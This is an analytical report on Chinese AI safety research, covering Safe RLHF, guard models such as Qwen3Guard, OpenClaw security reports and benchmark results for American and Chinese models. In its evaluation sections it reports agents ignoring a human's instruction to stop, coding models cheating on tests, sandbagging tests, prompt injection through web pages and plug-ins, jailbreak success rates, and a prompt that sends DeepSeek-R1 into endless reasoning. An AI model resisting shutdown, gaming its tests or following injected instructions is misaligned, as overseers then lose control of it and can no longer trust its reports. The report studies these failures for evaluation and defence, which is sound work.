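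The best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as ships and frogs, and lets the attacker change each pixel by about 8 levels. Standard training gives 94.78% accuracy on normal pictures and 0% on attacked ones. Adversarial training has raised the second figure a great deal:

| Year | Method | Where the authors worked | Generated pictures | Accuracy under attack |
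|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training | MIT | None | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Separate penalty for changed answers | American universities | None | 53.08% |
| 2020 | Attack on the weights as well | Tsinghua and Peking University | None | 56.17% |
| 2021 | Generated pictures | DeepMind, London | 100 million | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Better generated pictures | Wuhan University and Sea AI Lab, Singapore | 50 million | 70.69% |
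| 2024 | Larger scale | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | 300 million | 73.71% |

The first three entries used the same network design, so their scores are fairly comparable. The later ones used larger networks, which accounts for part of the rise.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) has Chinese names on it but should be counted as American research, because its first author, Hongyang Zhang, worked at Carnegie Mellon and other authors worked at Berkeley. Its method splits the loss into a part for wrong answers on normal pictures and a part for answers that change under attack, and a setting controls the balance between them. The method won a second NeurIPS contest, in 2018, where attackers had to make changes 11.41% larger on average to fool it than to fool the next-best entry.

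Researchers at Tsinghua and Peking University in China developed the 2020 method, which slightly changes both the picture and the model's weights in the most damaging direction during training. This keeps the model from depending on a precise combination of weights that happens to suit the training pictures. Earlier, a group at Peking University reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by confining most of the repeated calculation to the network's first layer.

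Memorising the training pictures is a serious problem in adversarial training, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 of them. DeepMind used a diffusion model, a program that makes pictures by gradually removing noise from random pixels, to produce millions more. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), by Zekai Wang, Tianyu Pang and colleagues, used a newer diffusion model from Nvidia. With half as many generated pictures as DeepMind and the same size of network, it gained 4.6 percentage points. Wang was at Wuhan University. Pang had been on the Tsinghua team that won Google's contest, but by then worked at Sea AI Lab in Singapore.

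In April 2026 Wang and Pang's model ranked fifth on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and a smaller version ranked tenth. American institutions held seven of the top ten places, including the top four. The ninth-place entry came from a group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore with co-authors in Hong Kong. None of the top ten came from mainland China alone. This is a poor result for the country that publishes the most on the subject, but the leaderboard uses only tiny images, which are a small part of the field, and many groups never submit to it.

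The ranking is also out of date. Its newest entries are from 2024, and as of September 2025 the software index Ecosyste.ms listed the project's last code change as March 2025. Much of the field has since shifted to attacks on language models.

Wang and Pang's model ranks higher on CIFAR-100, a harder version with a hundred categories, where RobustBench places it first at 42.66%. The second-place entry, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, consists of Wang and Pang's trained weights with an extra filtering step. The filter seemed to add about two points on the standard test, for a score of 44.78%, but an attack designed with the filter in mind lowered the score to 42.25%, slightly below that of Wang and Pang's original model.

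## Safety data, guard models and security reports for language models

An image classifier fails by giving a wrong label, but a chatbot can also fail by giving a correct answer, for example when someone asks how to poison a neighbour. Developers try to prevent this by training the chatbot to refuse and by running a guard model alongside it. Chatbots that can act on a computer also need protection from attackers who try to take them over. Chinese groups have published work in all these areas that American developers can use directly.

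### Training under a limit on harm

Most developers shape a chatbot's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method developed in American and British laboratories. The chatbot writes several answers to the same question and people pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly.

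The method is hard to apply when an answer is both useful and dangerous. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal but less safe. A rater who can pick only one must decide how much weight to give helpfulness and safety, and raters differ on this.

Dai and colleagues at Peking University asked raters to first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" means that it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The raters then compared two answers to the same question, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

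Two models learn from these judgements. The reward model R gives each answer a helpfulness score, and it learns to set the scores so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The cost model C learns from the harm comparisons in the same way, with higher scores for more harmful answers. It also learns from the safe and unsafe labels to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

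The team then trains the chatbot to solve this problem:

maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to (average of C(x, y)) + d ≤ 0

Here x is a question, y is the chatbot's answer and d sets how strict the limit is. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to cost less than zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost. The average can meet the limit even if one answer's cost is far above zero. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which satisfies the limit if d is 0. The team set d to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in later rounds, when the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

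To enforce the limit, the team turns it into a penalty with an adjustable weight, the multiplier λ:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ) ]

θ stands for the chatbot's weights, J_R is the average reward, and J_C is the average cost plus d. The program alternates between improving θ and updating λ by this rule:

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · J_C

When the answers break the limit, J_C is positive and λ rises, so the next round of updates penalizes harmful answers more heavily. When the answers are well within the limit, λ falls and training focuses more on helpfulness. In the first round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01, so a single update would have raised λ to about 1.02 if J_C were 2, or lowered it to about 0.98 if J_C were −2.

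The team started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that Stanford researchers had made from Meta's LLaMA, and ran the whole procedure three times. On the team's test questions, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters put the final version 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above for harmlessness on the Elo scale used in chess, where those gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of the time. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values for the penalty weight, and none did as well as letting the weight change.

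The results come from one small model, Alpaca-7B, which predates almost everything in use today, and the team chose the test questions and hired the raters. The model was also easy to improve, since more than half of its answers to these questions were harmful. The case for rating helpfulness and safety separately looks stronger to me than the headline number suggests, because raters agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, compared with 61.7% when they had to give a single verdict.

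American researchers have since worked on the method's weak points. A group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst replaced the plain average with a guarantee that holds at a stated level of confidence. In 2026 the group's lead author proposed a limit on the whole distribution of costs, which makes it harder for many good answers to offset a few terrible ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises both and presents a version that applies the trade-off while the chatbot answers, without changing its weights. The large American companies don't publish their training methods in detail, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them uses Safe RLHF.

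### BeaverTails and the American guards trained on it

The same Peking University group published its ratings in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The dataset has 333,963 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels. Many are repeats, because on average 3.34 people rated each pair, and there are 99,734 distinct pairs on 16,851 questions. The dataset also has 361,903 comparisons for helpfulness and as many for harmlessness.

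The 14 harm categories include hate speech, violence, financial crime, privacy violation, drugs and weapons, self-harm, terrorism and child abuse. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe". The licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, lets anyone who gives credit copy and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes.

Much of the raw material is American. The questions come largely from red-teaming prompts that Anthropic published, and Alpaca-7B generated the answers. Peking University added the human judgement, which is the expensive part. More than 70 college-educated raters worked in English, and Ji and colleagues concede that the raters' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the view of harm in the data. The raters agreed on whether an answer was safe 82% of the time. They agreed on only 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness ones, where guessing would give about 50%. The safety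 labels are therefore much more reliable than the rankings, and training a guard model requires only the labels.

At least two American guard models learned from BeaverTails:

- Roblox, the gaming platform popular with children, trained its guard on about 384,000 examples, and 99,481 of them came from BeaverTails. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, also tested the guard on BeaverTails and on Safe RLHF data. They used DeepSeek-R1 to write the explanations in the training examples.
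- The University of Maryland and the bank Capital One trained DynaGuard, which checks conversations against rules that the user writes. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, drew half of the 80,000 examples for the first stage of training from BeaverTails and three American datasets. They started from Alibaba's Qwen3 weights.

IBM used BeaverTails only to test its guard models. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) trained the guards on synthetic data and on Anthropic's prompts, newly labeled by American raters. The guards had AUC scores of 0.873 and 0.895 on BeaverTails. AUC is the chance that a guard rates a random harmful text as riskier than a random harmless one. Nvidia doesn't list BeaverTails among the training data for its latest guard.

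The main American alternative is WildGuardMix, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Its training set has nearly 87,000 examples, but they are largely synthetic and were labelled by GPT-4, according to *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026). That is probably why developers who already have WildGuardMix still add BeaverTails.

The licence bans commercial use of the data. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban extends to a model trained on it, so a company that wants to sell such a guard model should ask Peking University first.

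### How Qwen3Guard works

Alibaba's Qwen team published Qwen3Guard in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Developers can download it instead of training their own guard model. It comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and covers 119 languages and dialects, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

Most guard models sort text into safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" label for text that some developers would block and others would allow. Developers can treat this text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). To find it, the Qwen team split its 1.19 million training examples in half. On each half, it trained a stricter and a more lenient guard by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples, then used both to label the other half. It marked an example controversial when the two labels differed. Nvidia's AEGIS dataset, an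 earlier American example of the idea, has a "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous text, according to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024).

One version of Qwen3Guard checks finished answers, and another, called Stream, checks an answer as the chatbot writes it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Stream's training data had to mark where an answer turns harmful. The team cut each harmful answer off at successive points and had several models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, and a larger Qwen model classified the text up to the cut as already unsafe, the team marked that point as the start of the harm.

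Stream raises an alarm only after two flagged tokens in a row, which prevents some false alarms. In nearly 86% of 813 test answers, the first alarm fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked. Detection was slower when a model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and Stream caught the harm within 128 tokens about 67% of the time. Stream is about two points less accurate than the version that reads finished answers.

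The Qwen team compared its guards with American ones by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts a guard catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a guard flags 100 texts, is right about 80 of them and misses 20 other harmful ones, its F1 is 80. The table shows scores for the largest Qwen3Guard in strict mode. The averages in its row and all averages for Chinese prompts are recalculated from the team's individual scores.

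| Guard model | English prompts | English answers | Chinese prompts, without politics | Chinese political prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 86.2 | 83.6 | 78.0 | 88.6 |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 85.8 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 17.8 |
| NemoGuard 8B (Nvidia) | 82.9 | 78.1 | 55.9 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 79.4 | 70.7 | 58.5 | 19.8 |
| ShieldGemma 27B (Google) | 70.0 | 65.9 | 58.9 | 15.3 |

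The team reports a higher average for English prompts, 90.0, because it uses the better mode's score on each test. A developer has to choose one mode without knowing the correct labels, and either mode averages about 86, barely ahead of WildGuard. The lead on English answers is larger, at nearly four points in strict mode.

Nvidia's figures support the ranking, and Nvidia had no incentive to overstate a competitor's results. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) found Qwen3Guard the strongest rival to Nvidia's new guard on text. Qwen3Guard scored 0.89 to Nvidia's 0.85 on prompts and 0.86 to 0.83 on answers. Across several languages, the two were level on prompts and Nvidia's guard was ahead on answers. Nvidia's guard can also judge images, which Qwen3Guard can't.

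### Political content

Qwen3Guard's list of harms includes "Politically Sensitive Topics". The written definition covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public, and it would fit in an American company's policy. American guard models can have political categories too, and Roblox's categories include "Political Figures and Entities".

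The test data suggest that the Qwen team had something broader in mind. Its political test set has 1,412 prompts in Chinese, 862 of which the team counts as harmful. WildGuard's score of 17.8 implies that it flagged only about one in ten of those, assuming few false alarms. The test set is in-house, so outsiders can't check whether the unflagged ones were dangerous lies that American guards missed or questions that an American developer would want a chatbot to answer. An Alibaba guard has to be useful to companies that must follow China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to subvert state power.

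Qwen3Guard reports a category with each warning, so an American developer can write a rule that ignores warnings in the political category. The rule would also discard any correct warnings about election lies, and it would not cover warnings about political text that the guard puts in another category, such as "Unethical Acts", which includes defamation and extremism. Deleting the political category from the guard's instructions may not help much, since training has already shaped the weights. Before relying on the guard, a developer should test it on ordinary questions about Taiwan, Xinjiang or the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square to see what it flags.

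The labels in BeaverTails also need checking before use. One of its 14 categories is "Controversial Topics, Politics", which the Peking University group defines as discussion of divisive topics or political ideologies. A developer who trains on the data unchanged may get a guard model that treats an argument about abortion as harmful. The simplest fix is to relabel examples as safe if raters marked them unsafe only under this category.

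The guard's political judgements matter more if a developer uses it to train a chatbot, because the chatbot can learn them. The Qwen team tried such training on a small Qwen3 model. When the only reward was for answers that the guard classified as safe, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, refusals fell to 5.3%, while the share of answers that WildGuard classified as safe still rose from 64.7% to 98.1%. Both WildGuard and WildJailbreak, the dataset that supplied the training prompts, are American.

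### Guards released in 2026

Alibaba has another guard model, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, also based on Qwen3. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes it as giving an initial verdict in its first token, then a written explanation if the developer asks for one. The model attaches a confidence score to each risk, so a developer can set the threshold for blocking.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's AgentDoG reviews the actions of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It reports where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. The laboratory released it in three sizes, some based on Qwen and some on Meta's Llama, along with a test of 500 human-checked agent sessions. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the laboratory's researchers say AgentDoG diagnoses unsafe behaviour better than GPT-5.2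 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both general models are now out of date.

Chinese models and software also go into American guards that compete with these. Nvidia's new guard is based on Google's Gemma, but Singh and colleagues used a large Qwen model to write the reasoning in part of the training data and a smaller one to shorten it. They trained the guard with LlamaFactory, a free tool from researchers at Beihang University in Beijing. Nvidia has released the guard's weights and most of its training data.

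### Security reports on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that spread quickly in China in early 2026. An agent like this reads web pages and messages and can run commands on its user's computer, so instructions hidden in a web page could make it leak data. China's industry ministry warned about some versions on February 5, and the national cybersecurity emergency team followed with a warning in March.

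Concordia AI singles out three pieces of technical work that Chinese researchers published on the agent. Tsinghua and Ant Group produced a five-layer security framework covering the agent's whole life cycle. The Beijing AI Safety Institute, apparently the short name of Zeng Yi's institute, produced a tool for auditing the agent's security. Researchers at CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a flaw and supplied a patch.

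The framework and the audit tool are public, so a company in Texas that runs OpenClaw can use them as easily as one in Hangzhou. Concordia AI doesn't name the recipient of the flaw report, but such a report would normally go to OpenClaw's maintainers, who publish security advisories on the code-sharing site GitHub. The flaw report is the easiest of the three to benefit from, because a patch that the maintainers accept reaches every user who updates, including Americans who have never heard of CAICT.

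It was also one of hundreds of flaws reported in OpenClaw, which had 470 published advisories by April 15, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), and 602 by May 15, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). Chinese researchers may have reported others, but neither count is broken down by the reporter's country.

Chinese research on attacks can also help defenders. One study found that malicious plug-ins for coding agents worked 95% of the time across four language models when the attacker disguised them as normal steps in a task, compared with 11% for cruder attempts. The study recommends checking whether a plug-in's code does what its documentation describes.

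Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker privately. The maker prepares a fix, and the flaw gets a public number called a CVE identifier. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds a severity score. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that of 2,099 flaws in Chinese products that became public between October 2025 and September 2026, 94% have a CVE identifier and appear in the American database. Since 2021, Chinese rules have also required makers to tell the industry ministry about flaws.

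### Tencent's report to Tesla

The best-known Chinese report to an American maker of AI came from Tencent's Keen Security Lab, which had found ways to break into Tesla cars remotely in 2016 and 2017. In 2019 the lab published a study of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after sending its findings to Tesla. A few small stickers on the road could make the system detect a lane that wasn't there and steer towards oncoming traffic. The lab also made the car's camera system falsely detect rain and turn on the wipers.

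Tesla replied that it had fixed the main software flaw with updates in 2017 and 2018, before the lab reported the research. It dismissed the stickers as unrealistic, saying a driver can take over at any time.

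## Safety evaluations of AI models published in China

A safety evaluation gives many models the same questions or tasks and scores the results so that readers can compare them, whereas Tencent's researchers were looking for flaws in one product. Chinese institutions now publish several large evaluations, some of which cover American models.

### How an evaluation works

The testers choose risk areas, such as privacy, hate speech or biological weapons, and write prompts for each. A privacy prompt might ask the model to work out a stranger's home address from their holiday photographs. They test AI agents by giving them tasks in a simulated office or computer network. They may also apply one or more jailbreaks to every prompt. A judge then decides whether each answer is harmful, and the share judged harmful is the attack success rate.

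The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or, increasingly, another language model. Using a model is cheap, but its mistakes matter most when the tested models rarely fail. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as harmful, a model that refuses all 300 harmful requests will appear to fail about three times, and a rival with one real failure may score better by luck. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because a program can mark them, but they measure what a model knows rather than what it would help someone do.

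### Two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 American and Chinese models. The team works at Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and many members also work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The benchmark covers 94 kinds of risk in 20 categories. Six concern the content of a chatbot's answers: privacy, crime, misinformation, physical and psychological harm, hate, and sexual content, including any involving minors. The team gave 18 of the models prompts from these six categories, first as plain requests and then with five jailbreak methods.

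| Model | Developer | Attack success rate, plain requests | Attack success rate, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.00% | 0.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.00% | 0.27% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 0.33% | 0.73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 0.33% | 9.60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 1.33% | 30.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 4.33% | 33.07% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 11.67% | 45.33% |

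Two of the rows are versions of one model. DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale share an architecture, but DeepSeek optimised Speciale for long chains of reasoning.

The team probably used 50 plain requests per heading, or 300 in all, because the scores for plain requests are multiples of 2%, apart from one apparent typing error. The jailbreak scores are multiples of 0.4%, which fits 250 attempts per heading, or 50 prompts under each of five attacks. If so, V3.2 gave one harmful answer to the 300 plain requests and Speciale gave 35. On the 50 plain requests about privacy, V3.2 gave no harmful answers and Speciale gave 13. In the 1,500 jailbreak attempts, V3.2 gave 144 harmful answers and Speciale gave 680.

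A gap of 1 to 35 is much too wide to be due to chance, but the gap of 1 to 6 between V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on plain requests could easily be due to chance. The two Claude 4.5 models are clearly the most resistant to jailbreaks, although an older Claude model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, failed more often than Kimi K2.5.

Tong and colleagues think Speciale shows a trade-off between reasoning and safety, in which a network of fixed size has limited capacity and intensive training in one skill makes it less likely to refuse. That may be right, but one pair of models can't rule out the simpler explanation that DeepSeek gave Speciale less safety training. In the same results, the attack success rate under jailbreaks fell from 18.00% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 to 0.73% for K2.5, and from 33.07% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.73% for a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, even though the newer models are presumably better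 at reasoning. An American company that wants to know whether a DeepSeek model is safe therefore has to ask about that particular set of weights.

The averages can also understate what an attacker could get by trying all five jailbreaks on each prompt. On V3.2, that attacker would get 9.6% of the forbidden answers if the jailbreaks all succeed on the same prompts, and up to 48% if they succeed on different ones. For Speciale, the range is 45% to 100%.

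The judge in this test probably mistook few refusals for harmful answers, since it found only one harmful answer among 1,500 from Claude Haiku 4.5. But a judge can miss harmful answers, which would make every model look safer than it is. A model can also get a low rate of harmful answers by refusing too often, as the small Qwen3 model in Alibaba's guard experiment did.

### What the Chinese tests add about American models

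Twelve of the 22 models are American, and their most striking result comes from an agent test that Tong and colleagues wrote because no standard one existed. In the test, a human tells an agent to stop partway through a long task that it has a strong incentive to finish. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale disobeyed every time. The ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2 disobeyed 33% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disobeyed 2% of the time.

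If this result holds up, OpenAI and Google would have good reason to care. But scores of exactly 100% for three unrelated models can also come from the test set-up, such as when a scoring program misreads the format of their replies. Tong and colleagues have put the benchmark on GitHub, so engineers at either company can rerun the test and see what their models did.

There are other reasons to check before quoting these figures:

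- Two models have disobedience rates of 0.09% and 0.11%, while every other rate in the column is a whole number. The true figures are probably 9% and 11%.
- The test of how well humans can oversee a model uses GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Fourteen of the 21 models have a "violation rate" between 74% and 79%. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would give 75% wrong answers, and models this strong do far better than guessing. The rate must measure something else, or the scoring went wrong.
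- DeepSeek-V3.2 has a failure rate of 49.1% on a test built from photographs, although it reads only text.

The results for dangerous science questions have a similar weakness. Without jailbreaks, Tong and colleagues counted roughly a quarter of answers as harmful for nearly every model, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3. On questions about medicines, the rate was between 51% and 63% for eight of the models. Developers' safeguards differ a lot, so such similar scores suggest that the judge counted some ordinary pharmacology as harmful. With jailbreaks, the scores differed more, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and Speciale all above 50% and the Claude models still low.

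Concordia AI also regularly tests American models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in 2025, covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI uses benchmarks that other researchers have published, so Americans can obtain most of the questions. It gives each model a capability score, a safety score and an overall risk index.

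According to Concordia AI's summary of its first report, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk in all four areas. They were also the only families whose models always scored above 80 on StrongReject, a test with 31 jailbreak methods. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok. Among Chinese families, risk for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax peaked early in three areas and then declined, while biological risk for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply.

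OpenAI and Anthropic would learn little from these evaluations because they run such tests on their own models. The results are more useful to someone choosing between companies, because one team ran the same tests on all the companies' models. Two Chinese groups with nothing to gain from praising Anthropic found Claude unusually hard to jailbreak. For an American buyer, that finding probably deserves more weight than Anthropic's tests of its own products.

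### Dangerous abilities and warning lines

A jailbreak test measures whether a model will help with something harmful. For the most severe risks, testers also want to know whether the model has the ability to help.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier risk reports cover seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The laboratory uses two thresholds for these areas, a yellow line and a red line. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone and can be released routinely with continued monitoring. Models between the lines are in the yellow zone, and their developers should add safeguards and control who uses them. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development, release or both. In its first report, in 2025, the laboratory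 placed every model it tested in the green or yellow zone.

The laboratory updated the work in February 2026 with *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which adds practical ways to reduce the risks. Its scheming tests cover dishonesty under pressure and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. Its collusion tests look at groups of agents that commit fraud together, according to the project page of AI45Lab. The name AI45Lab refers to the laboratory's "45-degree law", the idea that safety should rise as fast as capability, which would appear as a diagonal line on a chart.

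An American reader learns less from a zone than from a score, because two testers with identical results can put a model in different zones if they set different thresholds. A "green" rating can cover both a harmless model and one just below the next threshold. The laboratory has published its risk categories and methods, so others can at least dispute its thresholds. It also builds its own language models, the Intern series, so it is not a fully independent evaluator.

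Cyberattacks are easier to judge, because an attack on a test network either succeeds or fails. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench to test models' ability to carry out such attacks. AI Safety in China described the benchmark in late 2025. Earlier tests often gave a model one machine with one known flaw. PACEbench has networks of several machines, some of which may have no flaw. It also includes attacks that require several steps in the right order, and real defensive software. Seven frontier models completed some of the simple tasks but did much worse on the larger networks. None got past the web application firewalls, which filter traffic to a website. The team concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat.

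Within a year that conclusion was out of date. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, one American and one Chinese, that can build complete attacks on software without human help. PACEbench's design is still useful to American testers, but its results are now mostly of historical interest.

Concordia AI had noticed the trend earlier. In the year before its first report, the best score on a test of cyberattack knowledge rose from 68.9 to 88.0, and on a test of exploiting flaws from 55.4 to 91.7. Models had matched or passed human experts in some biological abilities, and four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, beat experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Safeguards had not kept up with these abilities. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than four fifths of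 the questions, and 35% refused fewer than one fifth.

Concordia AI concluded in its report for the first quarter of 2026, published in May, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on July 19, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The two findings are compatible if models gained dangerous abilities faster than developers improved refusals. An index has no natural unit, so a threefold rise does not mean that an attack has become three times as likely. Some of the rise could also come from version 2.0 itself, if Concordia AI changed how it calculates the index.

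Concordia AI does not build models, so it has no product to protect. But it co-wrote the risk framework behind the Shanghai reports with the laboratory, so when the two agree, their opinions are not entirely independent.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

In July 2025, CAICT published safety ratings for 15 open-weight models that write code, testing a risk that matters directly to American programmers. Nine of the models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China) and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI.

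CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Testers without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of requests for malicious changes to existing code. According to CAICT, 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. That could be a share of all outputs or of the working attack code, and the second reading would put it at about 3% of attempts.

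CAICT usually publishes its results without naming the models, so an American company that uses one of them would have to repeat the tests to learn which two were high risk. The tests also covered no American models, so they don't show whether the Chinese ones were unusually bad. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often under attack. That could mean a rise from 1% to 3%, which would be a minor flaw, or from 20% to 60%, which would make the model unfit for use.

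CAICT does not sell models, but much of its regular testing depends on companies' cooperation. It planned to run its 2026 tests in June and July on models that companies had registered, then issue certificates and publicise the results. Companies that expect to do badly may not register.

CAICT's original benchmark, from April 2024, included topics such as a model's desire for power. The results it published in 2025 covered only coding models and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. All 15 models in the hallucination test made things up more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI. In February 2026, CAICT released Benchmark 2.0, which again covered frontier risks, including deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. Concordia AI noted that the tests CAICT had announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark.

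The first results of 2026 were for agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful text, but many failed to refuse malicious tasks, which a test of answers alone would miss. CAICT acknowledges in its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), that AI is harder to test than conventional computer systems.

Some Chinese findings on DeepSeek-R1 are specific enough for Americans to use immediately. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and CAICT and Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of those reasoning texts. A company that filters only the final answers would miss this content. Sensitive content in China includes political content, so the share that would concern an American company may be smaller.

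A Peking University group found that the prompt "The distance between two paths in a tree" sent R1 into reasoning that never ended, and that random garbled characters could do the same. Anyone who runs R1 for customers pays for the computing time, so a malicious user could run up a large bill with little effort. Limiting the length of the reasoning would prevent most of the damage. An American engineer can test the prompt in a minute without relying on anyone else's grading of the output.

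### What developers disclose about their own models

Chinese developers disclose less about safety than the public evaluations might suggest. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for action on catastrophic AI risk, surveyed nine AI companies for its 2026 safety report. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Neither did xAI in the United States or Mistral in France.

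DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in the journal *Nature* in September 2025. Its researchers rated the model alone as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably safer with the filters DeepSeek uses in its own service. An American who downloads the weights doesn't get those filters, so the lower rating applies. DeepSeek was evaluating its own model, but outsiders can repeat the tests on the same weights, which they can't do with GPT-4o.

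In 2026 DeepSeek also described how it limits reward hacking in agents, and Concordia AI covered the description in October. Reward hacking happens when a model earns a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted. For example, a coding agent might change the test program so that its broken code passes. A description of such methods can be more useful abroad than a safety score because other developers can try them on their own models.

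Tong and colleagues provide a partial check on DeepSeek's earlier models. They gave models coding tasks that could only be passed by cheating. DeepSeek-V3.2 cheated on 0.65% of the tasks and Speciale on 1.94%. No Chinese or American model exceeded 2%, which suggests that cheating was too easy to resist in this version of the test for the results to show which developers have better methods.

Z.ai announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but at first gave it only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). It also opened OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to look for flaws in code. A researcher at Concordia AI believed Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

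Z.ai had good reason for caution, because GLM-5.3 is good at finding software flaws. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of this skill, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Z.ai and its partners, including Tsinghua and several security companies, used the model to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, among them Android, Windows and macOS. The reports describe this work as red-teaming, but it tested other people's software, so the number of flaws is evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do and does not measure how well it refuses to help criminals.

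Z.ai said it protects GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and with training to reject malicious tasks (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). In late September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

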